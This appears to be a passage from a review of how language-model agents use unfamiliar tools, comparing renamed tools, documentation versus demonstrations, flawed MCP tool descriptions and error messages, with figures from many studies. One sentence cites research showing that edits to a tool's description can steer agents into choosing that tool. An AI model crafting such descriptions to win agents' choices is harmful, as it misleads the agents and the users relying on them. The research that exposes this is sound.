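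Small models differ a good deal in how well they choose renamed tools, even on simple tasks. Wu and colleagues replaced the names of 15 tools with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and inputs. Qwen 3 4B still chose correctly every time, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model of about the same size, fell from 100% to 80%. Accuracy for the version of Gemma without instruction tuning fell from 73% to 47%.

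*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found larger losses. Llama 3.1-8B selected the right tool 58.1% of the time with the original names and 31.9% with meaningless ones, although the descriptions had not changed. When the researchers shuffled the real names among the tools, so that most were wrong, the model scored 48.6%. If it had just relied on the names, it should have done worse with wrong names than with meaningless ones. The researchers suggest that models benefit from plausible-looking names, even on the wrong tool. Meaningless names may therefore hurt a small model's performance for reasons that have little to do with the information they remove. If so, a test with random identifiers will underestimate how well the model can read the descriptions.

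### Changing tools after training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these comparisons, in experiments they call OpenAgent. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, with functions such as finding a phone number, measuring a distance or calculating a ticket price. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings, so no model could already know the answers. Tasks took one to six calls.

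They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, and trained two versions of it on 6,050 examples. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning, trying the tasks and receiving rewards mainly for right answers. They then changed the tools and tested all three models on 880 new tasks:

- In one test, they gave tools new names with the same meaning, so that `search_map_coordinates` became `lookup_location_latlong`.
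- In another, they erased the meaning altogether with names such as `Tool_c3d8`.
- For the misleading names, they kept a familiar name but rewrote the description to rule out its old use, and supplied a new tool for the job.
- They also changed a rule, so that a discounted ticket cost 0.1 times the full price and no longer 0.5 or 0.2 times.
- Finally, they reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other. For example, a tool that had found a name from a phone number now found a phone number from a name.

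The figures below are the shares of tasks each model answered correctly at the end of training. For names and rules, each figure is an average over two or three tools that Lv and colleagues changed one at a time.

| Change | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Names with the same meaning | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Erased names | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
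| Misleading names | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Changed rule | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Lv and colleagues mostly report losses as a percentage of each model's own score on the unchanged tools, which readers could mistake for percentage points. When the adult ticket tool had the misleading name, the starting model and the reinforcement-learning model both lost about 30% of their scores. The starting model fell 9 points, from 29 to 21, and the reinforcement-learning model fell 27 points, from 91 to 64. The fine-tuned model lost 50%, or 41 points, but still answered twice as many questions as the starting model.

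One of the reported losses also seems to have the wrong label. The paper's summary lists a loss of 28.0% for the fine-tuned model under reversed dependencies, but the detailed results list 51.8%. The 28.0% figure matches a different test, in which the researchers switched the whole task from places in Beijing to medical facilities.

The misleading names are the most revealing part, because a model that ignores the description will call the wrong tool. In one case, `calculate_distance_by_coords` was newly described as returning only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. A model called it anyway and gave the result as its answer. The fine-tuned model called the forbidden ticket tool at a rate of 23%, compared with 5% after reinforcement learning and under 2% for the starting model. Fine-tuning had made the model much better at the task but also more reliant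 on the tool names it had seen in training.

A model can state a changed rule and still fail to apply it correctly. In one example, the fine-tuned model correctly stated the new factor of 0.1 but then gave 18.8 divided by 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. The reinforcement-learning model's performance did not drop on this test.

Both trained models did badly when dependencies were reversed, often acting as if the old order still held. This test appears to have changed three tools at once, so its losses are not directly comparable with the others. The name and rule changes affected only one tool at a time, and many of the 880 tasks presumably never needed that tool. The losses on tasks that did need it must have been larger than the table shows.

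Lv and colleagues trained one small model once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, which isn't enough to conclude that the first method teaches models to read and the second teaches them to memorise. Some results depended on when training stopped. The fine-tuned model scored 15.1% with reversed dependencies after 600 steps and 39.7% after 800. The training examples also differed, because fine-tuning used only clean, successful runs, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning met errors and had to deal with them.

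The training examples explain at least part of the gap. When Lv and colleagues added altered names and unexpected responses to the fine-tuning data, the loss on the misleading ticket tool fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. They also replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both models. They saw the same general pattern, so the results do not depend entirely on the artificial setting.

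For the trained models, these were altered versions of familiar tools. The starting model had not been trained on the tools, so its results are closer to zero-shot use. It kept about three-quarters of its modest score when the names became meaningless, which suggests that it had been using the descriptions, though not very well.

### What small models show about frontier models

None of the renaming experiments with tools in this section used a leading model of 2026. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often lose track of a task for reasons that would not affect much larger models, and even a model as small as Qwen 3 4B can handle meaningless names when the choice is simple. The sizes of the losses are therefore weak evidence about current frontier models.

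The tendency to rely on names may still carry over. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did, then asked larger models to summarise the code. On summaries of whole classes, which are units of related code, GPT-4o's score dropped from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, which is a weakness of the design. Accuracy at predicting a program's output also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs, even though the output does not depend on the names.

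These models were summarizing code, not calling tools, and they are old by now. But GPT-4o did about as well as DeepSeek V3 with ordinary names and far worse without them, so a high score with ordinary names did not predict a high score without them. Training could make a frontier model more or less dependent on names. Its developer will have given it much more practice with tools than Lv and colleagues gave their models, and the effect may depend on how varied that practice was.

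Deja's study is more recent, and its notation, tok, postdates the models' training data, so the models probably didn't succeed by remembering tok itself. Deja could measure how much the familiar BPMN keywords helped by replacing them with random strings, which would take very little extra work.

An assessor can do the same for any current model and tool. For the greenhouse, the assessor would run the same requests with the full description, with random names, with no description, and with the meaning of the angles reversed. The reversed version is the hardest to pass by accident. If the model sets the angle to 0 when the grower asks for plenty of air, it has almost certainly used the description.

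## Testing documentation against demonstrations

Removing a tool's description shows how much a model gains from it. To find out whether the description is enough, an assessor also has to vary the demonstrations, which gives four conditions:

- **No help.** The model gets the request and at most the tool's name.
- **Demonstrations only.** It sees several earlier requests, each with the correct commands.
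- **Documentation only.** It gets the manual and no worked requests.
- **Both.** It gets the manual and the worked requests.

A demonstration for the greenhouse might pair "the orchids need a little air for ten minutes" with a call that opens the orchid vents to 15 degrees for 10 minutes. From a few of these, a model could copy the format and guess that the vent setting is an angle, but it would not learn that 60 is the maximum. The manual gives the maximum, but a model given only the manual has to work out how to turn a request into calls.

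A comparison of documentation and demonstrations has to use the same tasks, model and scoring for both. The assessor should also try several sets of demonstrations, because a lucky choice can change the result, and check that no demonstration contains the answer to a test question.

### The renamed cloud commands

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, ran all four conditions on 200 renamed commands from Google Cloud's command-line program. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They wrote 50 questions about setting up cloud services, each of which needed at least two commands. The manual for all 200 commands was too long for the models' prompts, so a keyword search picked the ten most relevant pages for each question, and the researchers cut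 the text to at most 600 words.

The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that the next part explains.

| Help given | text-davinci-002 (older) | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.02–0.05 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.42–0.44 |

The ranges cover prompts with 5, 10 and 15 demonstrations, and each figure is an average over different sets of demonstrations. With the best single set, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.23 without the manual and 0.49 with it. Hsieh and colleagues stress that documentation alone beat the combination, but it did so only on average and by 0.01 to 0.03, which means very little on 50 questions. It is safer to conclude that demonstrations added no clear benefit once the model had the manual, whereas the manual more than doubled the score of a model that had only demonstrations.

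Fifteen demonstrations can't cover 200 commands and all their options. One question, for example, required the option `--port`, which the demonstrations did not include. With demonstrations alone, the model wrote `-P`, the equivalent option in a common Linux program for copying files. With the manual, it wrote `--port`, and it also created a message topic before sending messages to it, a step the question had not spelled out.

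The comparison may have favoured the manual, though. The search chose manual pages to suit each question, and the paper describes no such search for demonstrations. Demonstrations chosen the same way might have done better.

The commands were also only partly new. Google's `gcloud run deploy` became `llmcloud run deploy`, but options such as `--image` were unchanged, and some answers included ordinary Linux commands that kept their names. Those familiar commands account for part of the 0.13 that gpt-3.5-turbo scored with no help. With the manual, the model could combine the new names with what it remembered about Google Cloud. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn new names from a manual, but weaker evidence that it can learn a new system.

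### What an F1 of 0.45 means

F1 combines two shares. Precision, *P*, is the share of the commands the model wrote that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the required commands that it wrote. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the grower asks an agent to prepare the tomatoes for a cold night. The right answer has four commands:

```
greenhouse vent close tomatoes
greenhouse heating set tomatoes 16
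greenhouse lamps off tomatoes
greenhouse alarm on tomatoes
```

The model writes five:

```
greenhouse vent close tomatoes
greenhouse heating set tomatoes 61
greenhouse lamps off tomatoes
greenhouse irrigation on tomatoes
greenhouse night-mode tomatoes
```

Two of the five commands in the answer are correct, so *P* = 2/5. Two of the four required commands appear, so *R* = 2/4. F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.44, about the same as gpt-3.5-turbo's average with the manual. If the controller accepts 61 degrees, this answer would overheat the tomatoes. It also waters them unnecessarily, calls a command that does not exist and leaves the alarm off.

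A model could average 0.45 by giving answers like this one every time, or by answering 45% of the questions perfectly and scoring zero on the rest. A high F1 doesn't guarantee success either. If the model had written the four correct commands but left out the heating, it would have scored 0.86, and the tomatoes might have frozen. F1 is useful for comparing the four conditions, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do the job.

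### Standard benchmarks and image tools

Hsieh and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo on three existing benchmarks. In the table, the last column shows an earlier system that used demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Task | No help | Documentation only | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions, 7 tools | 78.25% | 79.91% | 79.20% |
| TabMWP | Maths problems about tables, 9 tools | 84.13% | 92.69% | 93.88% |
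| NLVRv2 | Judging statements about pairs of images, 20 tools | 0% | 63.4% | 69.1% |

The paper describes documentation alone as roughly equal to demonstrations. The ScienceQA result is weak evidence for this, because the model did nearly as well with neither. On the first two benchmarks, the earlier system's prompt included tool descriptions as well as demonstrations, so its results should be classed as using both.

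NLVRv2 is the clearest comparison, since the earlier system there had demonstrations and no manual. It averaged 43.1% with two demonstrations, 66.5% with four and 69.1% with twelve. With two, the result depended heavily on which ones the researchers picked (the standard deviation was 16 points). The score with the manual was 63.4%, higher than the average with two demonstrations but lower than with four. That score is less impressive than it looks, because each statement is either true or false and guessing would be right about half the time.

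Hsieh and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo manuals for three newly released image tools. Grounding DINO finds a named object in a picture, Segment Anything outlines it, and XMem follows it through a video. When asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model wrote a program that found the bench, outlined it and had an image generator fill the space with the sofa. When asked to track a cat, it found and outlined the cat in the first frame and passed the outline to XMem. Other developers had recently published the same two combinations under the names Grounded-SAM and Track Anything, and the researchers say that the model "re-invented" them.

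This claim is too strong. The paper's manual for Segment Anything includes a sample program that calls Grounding DINO first, and it says the replacing function can use the result. The model had to finish a chain of tool calls that the manual had mostly laid out. The paper also presents these as individual successes and gives no success rate.

The sample program points to a wider problem with the four conditions. The "documentation only" condition left out worked requests, but the manuals still contained sample calls, as software manuals often do. An assessor has to decide in advance whether sample calls count as documentation, and would remove them for a strict test of whether an agent can learn a tool from written descriptions alone.

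### Gorilla, recall and retrieval

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The team collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public websites, called hubs. They had GPT-4 write user requests for each call, then fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA-7B, on part of this material and named the result Gorilla. They counted a call as invented if it matched nothing in the collection.

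Without documentation, GPT-4 invented about 37% of its calls for Torch Hub and HuggingFace and 79% for TensorFlow Hub. Gorilla invented between 5% and 11%. The accuracy figures give a fuller picture:

| Model | Documentation | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 48.4% | 16.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | One page from a keyword search | 38.2% | 17.3% | 54.2% |
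| GPT-3.5 | The correct page | 66.3% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | None | 38.7% | 19.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4 | One page from a keyword search | 35.5% | 16.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 | The correct page | 66.1% | 85.1% | 55.9% |
| Gorilla | None | 59.1% | 71.7% | 83.8% |
| Gorilla | One page from a keyword search | 40.3% | 17.0% | 41.9% |
| Gorilla | The correct page | 67.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |

(On HuggingFace, the general models only had to name the right category of model, so their scores there are generous.)

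Gorilla beat GPT-4 when both had to recall API calls without documentation. Gorilla had trained on requests for calls from these same hubs, while GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned about them in pretraining. When GPT-3.5 had the correct documentation page, it scored within two points of Gorilla on every hub and slightly higher on one. GPT-4 is a partial exception, because it still invented 38% of its TensorFlow Hub calls with the correct page in the prompt.

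Retrieval explains most of the remaining difference. The keyword search returned a single page, often the wrong one, and on HuggingFace all three models fell to about 17%. Hsieh and colleagues supplied ten pages per question, so a bad first match probably mattered less.

Patil and colleagues also trained Gorilla both with and without documentation. On HuggingFace, the version trained without documentation scored 71.7% from memory but only 45.6% when given the correct page. The version trained with the correct page in every prompt scored 91.3% with that page and 0% without it. Training a model on an interface can therefore make it worse at using the interface's documentation. The table uses the first version for "None" and the second for the other rows.

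The two papers are consistent. Models from 2023 often made up calls to interfaces they remembered badly, but did far better when given the right page of documentation.

### Whether examples still help

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came close to repeating the four conditions. It asked models to complete short programs covering 133 functions from Ivy, a less common Python library. Each model received the correct documentation page, with an example that used the function differently from the task.

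| Model | No help | Example only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 77.4% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 74.4% | 82.7% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 62.4% | 78.2% | 66.2% |
| R1-Qwen32B (a reasoning model) | 57.9% | 74.4% | 83.5% | 85.0% |

Every model completed more tasks with only the description than with only the example. When given both, the weakest model completed 16 fewer of the 133 tasks than with the description alone, because models often copied the example's pattern when the task needed something else. The totals for the two strongest models changed by one or two tasks, a negligible difference.

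Chen and colleagues are better known for the opposite finding, that examples are the most valuable part of a manual page. In those tests, however, they had built each task from the example code on the page. Removing the example lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 79–90% to 56–84%, depending on the library, even when the model had the correct page. This drop mainly measures the benefit of having the answer in the prompt.

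Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, found the reverse ranking with a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which gained more from examples than from documentation. Across four benchmarks of 50 tasks each, it averaged 3.5% with no help, 25.5% with documentation, 42% with five examples and 47% with both. Command-line tasks were an exception, with documentation alone (50%) beating examples alone (44%). Much of the gain from examples came from learning the output format. On the benchmark with the strictest scoring, the model scored 2% with documentation alone and 24% with documentation and one example, and all the failures that remained with five examples were format errors. *MCP-Zero* (2025) similarly attributes a small gain from one example to the model learning how to phrase its request for a tool and what each field meant.

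Examples can show an agent what format to use, but constrained output now handles much of that. They can also teach conventions that are harder to describe than format. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested an agent that calculates how beams behave under load, with 500 runs per task. Without examples of how to use the functions, the agent's reliability on three tasks was 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%. Without instructions to reason step by step, its reliability on the first two was still 100% and 99.8%.

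Written rules don't always replace examples either. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) removed worked examples of breaking a problem into parts from Qwen3-32B's prompt, and the model's scores dropped sharply on all four benchmarks. Replacing the examples with a statement of the principles behind them lowered its F1 further. But this experiment concerned planning, which a tool's manual seldom covers.

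*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on documentation. It tested models on two new Python libraries, using versions that were probably not in the models' training data. It gave the models correct specifications of every function each problem required, so retrieval could not fail. On one library, numba-cuda, DeepSeek-V3's first-attempt score rose only from 30.0% to 39.0%, and Llama 3.1-70B's from 35.9% to 44.2%. The scores without the specifications are high because some problems can be solved in ordinary code.

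Some mistakes were elementary. A smaller model passed unconverted input to a multiplication function, even though it had a specification stating that the function needs at least one of the library's own arrays. It also gave only one input to a function that takes three.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on automatically generated examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 16.0% to 35.6% on numba-cuda and from 23.4% to 48.0% on the other library, ndonnx. As in Gorilla, practice with an interface helped a weak model a great deal. However, a model that has practised with a library is no longer using an unfamiliar tool. The models that struggled with the specifications all date from 2024 or earlier, because the libraries had to be new to the models.

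With newer models, the effect of any one part of a tool description is hard to predict. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tool descriptions, adding or removing 17 kinds of information one at a time. On data-analysis tasks, 12 of the 17 helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. Only 4 of the 14 tool collections they examined included usage examples, so many benchmark scores come from descriptions without them.

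The developers' advice is also mixed. In mid-2025, Anthropic told customers to prioritize descriptions over examples. Its current guide still ranks clear descriptions first but also recommends sample inputs for tools with nested or format-sensitive inputs. Anthropic measured a gain from adding sample calls on inputs of this kind, and *Advanced tool use* says tools with one simple input benefit less. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests adding examples to fix recurring failures but warns that they can make reasoning models perform worse. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its earlier reasoning models, recommends trying without examples first and, if they are needed, making sure they closely match the instructions.

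None of these studies ran all four conditions on a leading model of late 2026 with a tool that was certainly new to it. The best guess is that such a model needs no demonstrations for a simple, well-described tool but still benefits from a few when the tool has unusual conventions.

### Which of the old limits have gone

Prompt length limits agents less than it used to. In the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo's scores rose as the manual grew to 600 words, then fell. An agent today can start work with the tool descriptions from several MCP servers in its prompt, which is many times more text than gpt-3.5-turbo could use.

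Deja's results with tok suggest that models no longer need demonstrations, at least to get the syntax right. Developers can now prevent models from inventing tool names, the main complaint about GPT-4 in 2023, by turning on constrained output. This doesn't cover commands the model types into a command line or functions in a program it writes, which is where Patil and colleagues found the problem.

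Current agents can also make up for missing documentation by exploring. Hsieh and colleagues scored the commands as the model first wrote them, so it could not learn from an error. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, a 2026 benchmark, gave agents such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro questions about unfamiliar databases. Without descriptions of the data and hints about its faults, the agents made three to nine more calls per attempt, on average, to inspect the data. Accuracy sometimes fell, but it sometimes rose because a hint that didn't apply to a question could mislead the agent. An agent that can run `--help` can find the manual, so a test of how agents perform without documentation has to block that command or count those calls separately.

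Agents still have trouble choosing among many tools. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents with the descriptions of all 158 tools in the prompt were less likely to use any of them, and shuffling the descriptions changed the results on tasks where the tools were no help. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

Irrelevant documentation can also make models perform worse. Zhang and colleagues gave models ordinary programming problems while a search kept inserting pages about numba-cuda, a library for graphics processors. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. Another small model tried to use a graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were all in the same case.

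## When the description is poor, wrong or missing

Most agents in the experiments so far had accurate tool descriptions, because researchers wrote or checked them. Developers of real tools often leave out an important limit or forget to update the description when the tool changes. If an agent then fails, a tester can easily blame the model for a mistake that the description caused.

### Finding the cause of a failure

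*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. Its description tells the model to use either `period` or "start and end", but it doesn't list a start or end date among the inputs or give a date format. When asked about last March, the model uses `period` instead and downloads several years of prices. With another version of the tool, which lists `start_date` and `end_date` and gives their format, the model requests only the dates it needs. Hasan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the description, not the model. They are probably right, though the second version also drops `period`, so the model could no longer make the same mistake.

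A tester can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Call the tool by hand with inputs that ought to work. If the call fails, the fault is in the server.
2. Keep the model and correct the text. If the agent now succeeds, the text was at least part of the problem.
3. Keep the text and try a stronger model. If it succeeds, either the text was good enough or the stronger model guessed what was missing. The no-description control can help to tell these apart.

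The first check, which is easy to forget, is whether the agent can access the tool at all. Faults in registration or discovery can make a tool unavailable to the agent even though it exists in the server's code. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 issues in which developers had registered a tool incorrectly, for example with a faulty name or schema.

In a task with several steps, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The test in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the correct call at every step, whatever the agent chose. Each step starts from the right data, so a failure reflects how the agent handled that one tool. Running the same steps with two versions of the description shows how much the text matters. The scores are higher than the agent would get on its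 own, because the test corrects each mistake before the next step.

### How common the defects are

Hasan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. Three small language models rated each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the researchers counted an average below 3 as a defect.

| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Does not state the tool's limits | 89.8% |
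| Does not explain when or how to use it | 89.3% |
| Explains the inputs poorly | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or unhelpful examples | 77.9% |
| Does not state its purpose clearly | 56.0% |

Overall, 97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. Companies such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft did no better than volunteers. PayPal's whole description of `create_invoice`, for example, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

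The 97.1% figure overstates the problem. A description without good examples counts as defective, yet Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples did not significantly lower agents' performance. Some of the unclear purposes are also borderline. The tool `airbnb_search` got ratings of 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, just low enough to count as unclear, but most models could probably infer what it does. The missing limits are more worrying, because a model can seldom infer those from a tool's name.

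A larger survey, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), covered 10,831 servers and found thousands of cases where the description misstated what an input means or omitted what the tool returns.

### What fuller descriptions change

Hasan and colleagues then had a model rewrite the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks on real servers. The new versions added guidance, limits, explanations of the inputs and, for most tools, examples from actual calls.

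| Model | Success, original text | Success, fuller text | Steps, original text | Steps, fuller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. The extra steps sometimes helped. On one map task, Qwen3-Next-80B took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8.

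Results were worse with the fuller text in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area (16.67%). In three of the four, the drop was a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5's score on web searching fell from 27.3% to 18.2%, a drop of five tasks. But Hasan and colleagues had replaced the search server used for the original score, so the new text may not have caused that drop.

Most of the table has a similar problem. For three of the models, the researchers ran only the new descriptions and took the "original text" scores from the benchmark's earlier publication. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next-80B, which received a shortened version of the new text to save space. With the new text, it gained 5.6 points and used fewer steps, so the cleanest comparison supports the gain in success but not the extra steps.

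Even with the fuller text, all four models failed at least 70% of the tasks. Poor descriptions hurt their performance, but these older models also had many other difficulties.

Better descriptions also make models choose a tool more often. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one whose description followed the standard in *From Docs to Descriptions* 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits to a description can drastically increase a tool's use, so a developer can get agents to use a tool more without improving the tool itself.

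### Rewriting descriptions for unseen tools

Rewriting every description by hand would take a long time. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to do it, using a method called Trace-Free+. A trace is a record of an agent's calls and their results. The training went as follows:

1. They collected 5,576 working tools and set aside 4,585 for testing. This left 991 for training.
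2. A language model wrote 2,189 requests that used the training tools, typically about three tools per request.
3. An agent attempted the requests, and the researchers saved its successes and failures.
4. Another model improved each description, first by following general guidelines and then by adding rules drawn from the failures.
5. The small model learned to produce these improved descriptions. At first it usually saw a summary of the traces along with the original text. As training went on, it increasingly had to manage without the summary.

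After training, the small model needs only a new tool's original description and schema. It never calls the tool.

One of the test tools reports how walkable a neighbourhood is. Its description was "Get Walk Score", and its developer had copied the explanation of one input from a film database, so it listed the options "movie, series, episode". The small model wrote that latitude must be between −90 and 90, that two other inputs accept only the value `1`, and that the input with the copied explanation must be `json` or empty.

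The table shows the share of requests GPT-4.1 completed in the step-by-step test with each version of the tool descriptions. None of these tools appeared in the small model's training.

| Tools | Original | General guidelines only | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMDB, a film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
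| StableToolBench, single step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |

GPT-4.1 itself did not change, so the large gains on TMDB and Spotify show that much of its earlier failure came from the tool descriptions. General guidelines alone produced much of the improvement on Spotify and StableToolBench, and they worked slightly better on single-step requests. On BFCL, where the descriptions are less of an obstacle, Trace-Free+ added at most 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

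Guo and colleagues also compared rewriting tool descriptions with fine-tuning the agent. Fine-tuning a small agent on the 991 training tools raised its average on TMDB and Spotify only from 54.1% to 55.0%. Giving the same agent rewritten descriptions, without fine-tuning, raised the average to 62.1%.

The method's weakness is that the small model is guessing. The limits on latitude are common knowledge, but a schema can't show which values a server actually accepts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent limits, but they did not measure how often it does. If it wrongly wrote that `set_vent` allows at most 45 degrees, the greenhouse agent would never try 60, and no error would reveal the mistake.

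### Trying a tool to correct its documentation

Calling the tool can settle such questions. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, automated this approach:

1. A language model calls the tool with various inputs, reads the errors and adjusts the inputs until some calls succeed.
2. For each successful call, it writes a question that the call would answer. Working backwards like this ensures that every question has a working solution.
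3. The software keeps the clearest questions, with a preference for ones the agent gets wrong using the old documentation.
4. The model rewrites the documentation in light of those mistakes, and the software keeps the version that produces the most correct answers.
5. The agent receives the new documentation along with some of the questions and calls as demonstrations.

In one case, outdated documentation listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required inputs, when they were actually optional and named `from` and `to`. Play2Prompt first found that calls worked without the dates, and later found the right names. A rewriter working only from the old schema would have had no evidence of the error.

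Fang and colleagues tested the method on the part of BFCL whose functions actually run. They also deleted about half of the input descriptions at random and repeated the test:

| Model | Full text | Full text, after Play2Prompt | Half the input descriptions deleted | Half deleted, after Play2Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85.9% | 92.9% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 90.8% | 94.5% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
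| GPT-3.5 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 77.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

Trying the tools made up for most or all of the missing text. But the models still had the function names and general descriptions, and GPT-4o lost fewer than four points even without help, so the test was fairly easy. Part of the gain also came from demonstrations. When GPT-3.5 had the full text, it reached 89.0% with the new documentation alone and 91.9% with the demonstrations alone.

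The method has trouble with tools that need a long identifier or a login token, because the model is unlikely to guess a valid one. It also makes real calls, which are harmless if the tool looks up share prices but would spend money if it makes payments.

### Error messages written for people

An agent also learns about a tool from its error messages, as the greenhouse agent did with the wind limit. But many real error messages contain instructions the agent can't follow.

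Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included an instruction on what to do next. For problems with credentials, 62 of the 67 instructions were to run a terminal command, change a configuration file or visit a web page. A human developer can do all of these, but an agent may have only the server's tools.

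To measure the effect, Xu and Wu ran 24 tasks from BFCL up to a certain call and then made that call fail because the login had expired. The agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, so it had the credentials, and the login tool was on its list. It could recover by logging in and repeating the call. It had no terminal. Each model attempted every task three times with each message:

| Model | Cause of the error only | Cause and a terminal command | Loss from the command | Cause and the login tool's name |
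|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 points | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 points | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 points | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 points | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna (the smallest GPT-6) | 83% | 57% | 26 points | 88% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 points | 84% |

Naming the login tool restored average recovery to 84%, about the same as giving only the cause. The main benefit came from leaving out the command. Agent developers usually can't edit other people's servers, but they can get a similar result by having a small model delete the instructions from error messages. This raised recovery to 82%.

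Deleting the instruction would not have been enough for rate limits, which restrict how often a program may call a service. Agents recovered in 6% of cases when the error message ended "Wait before retrying." and in 5% when it gave only the cause. They recovered in 88% when it told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat. Surprisingly, they recovered in 59% when the message said only "Operation failed.", presumably because it gave them no reason to stop. In this experiment the repeated call always succeeded immediately, but a real service might reject it again.

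The wording of the message hardly mattered when the agent's own call was faulty, for example because it left out a required input. The agent could see the mistake in its call, and recovery stayed within four points across messages.

### Why a more capable model can lose more

GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of cases when the message gave only the cause, so it knew how to log in again. When the message included the command, it usually stopped. In 48 of its 68 unsuccessful runs, it left the repair to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in. The older models more often ignored the command and used the login tool.

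Xu and Wu call this "literal compliance". A model that follows written instructions closely treats the command as the proper repair, finds that the command won't run, and gives up on a repair it could have made. They cite OpenAI's developer guidance, which warns that Astra can take written boundaries too seriously and may hand work back sooner than GPT-5.6 Sol. If training makes newer models follow instructions more closely, bad instructions will harm their performance more.

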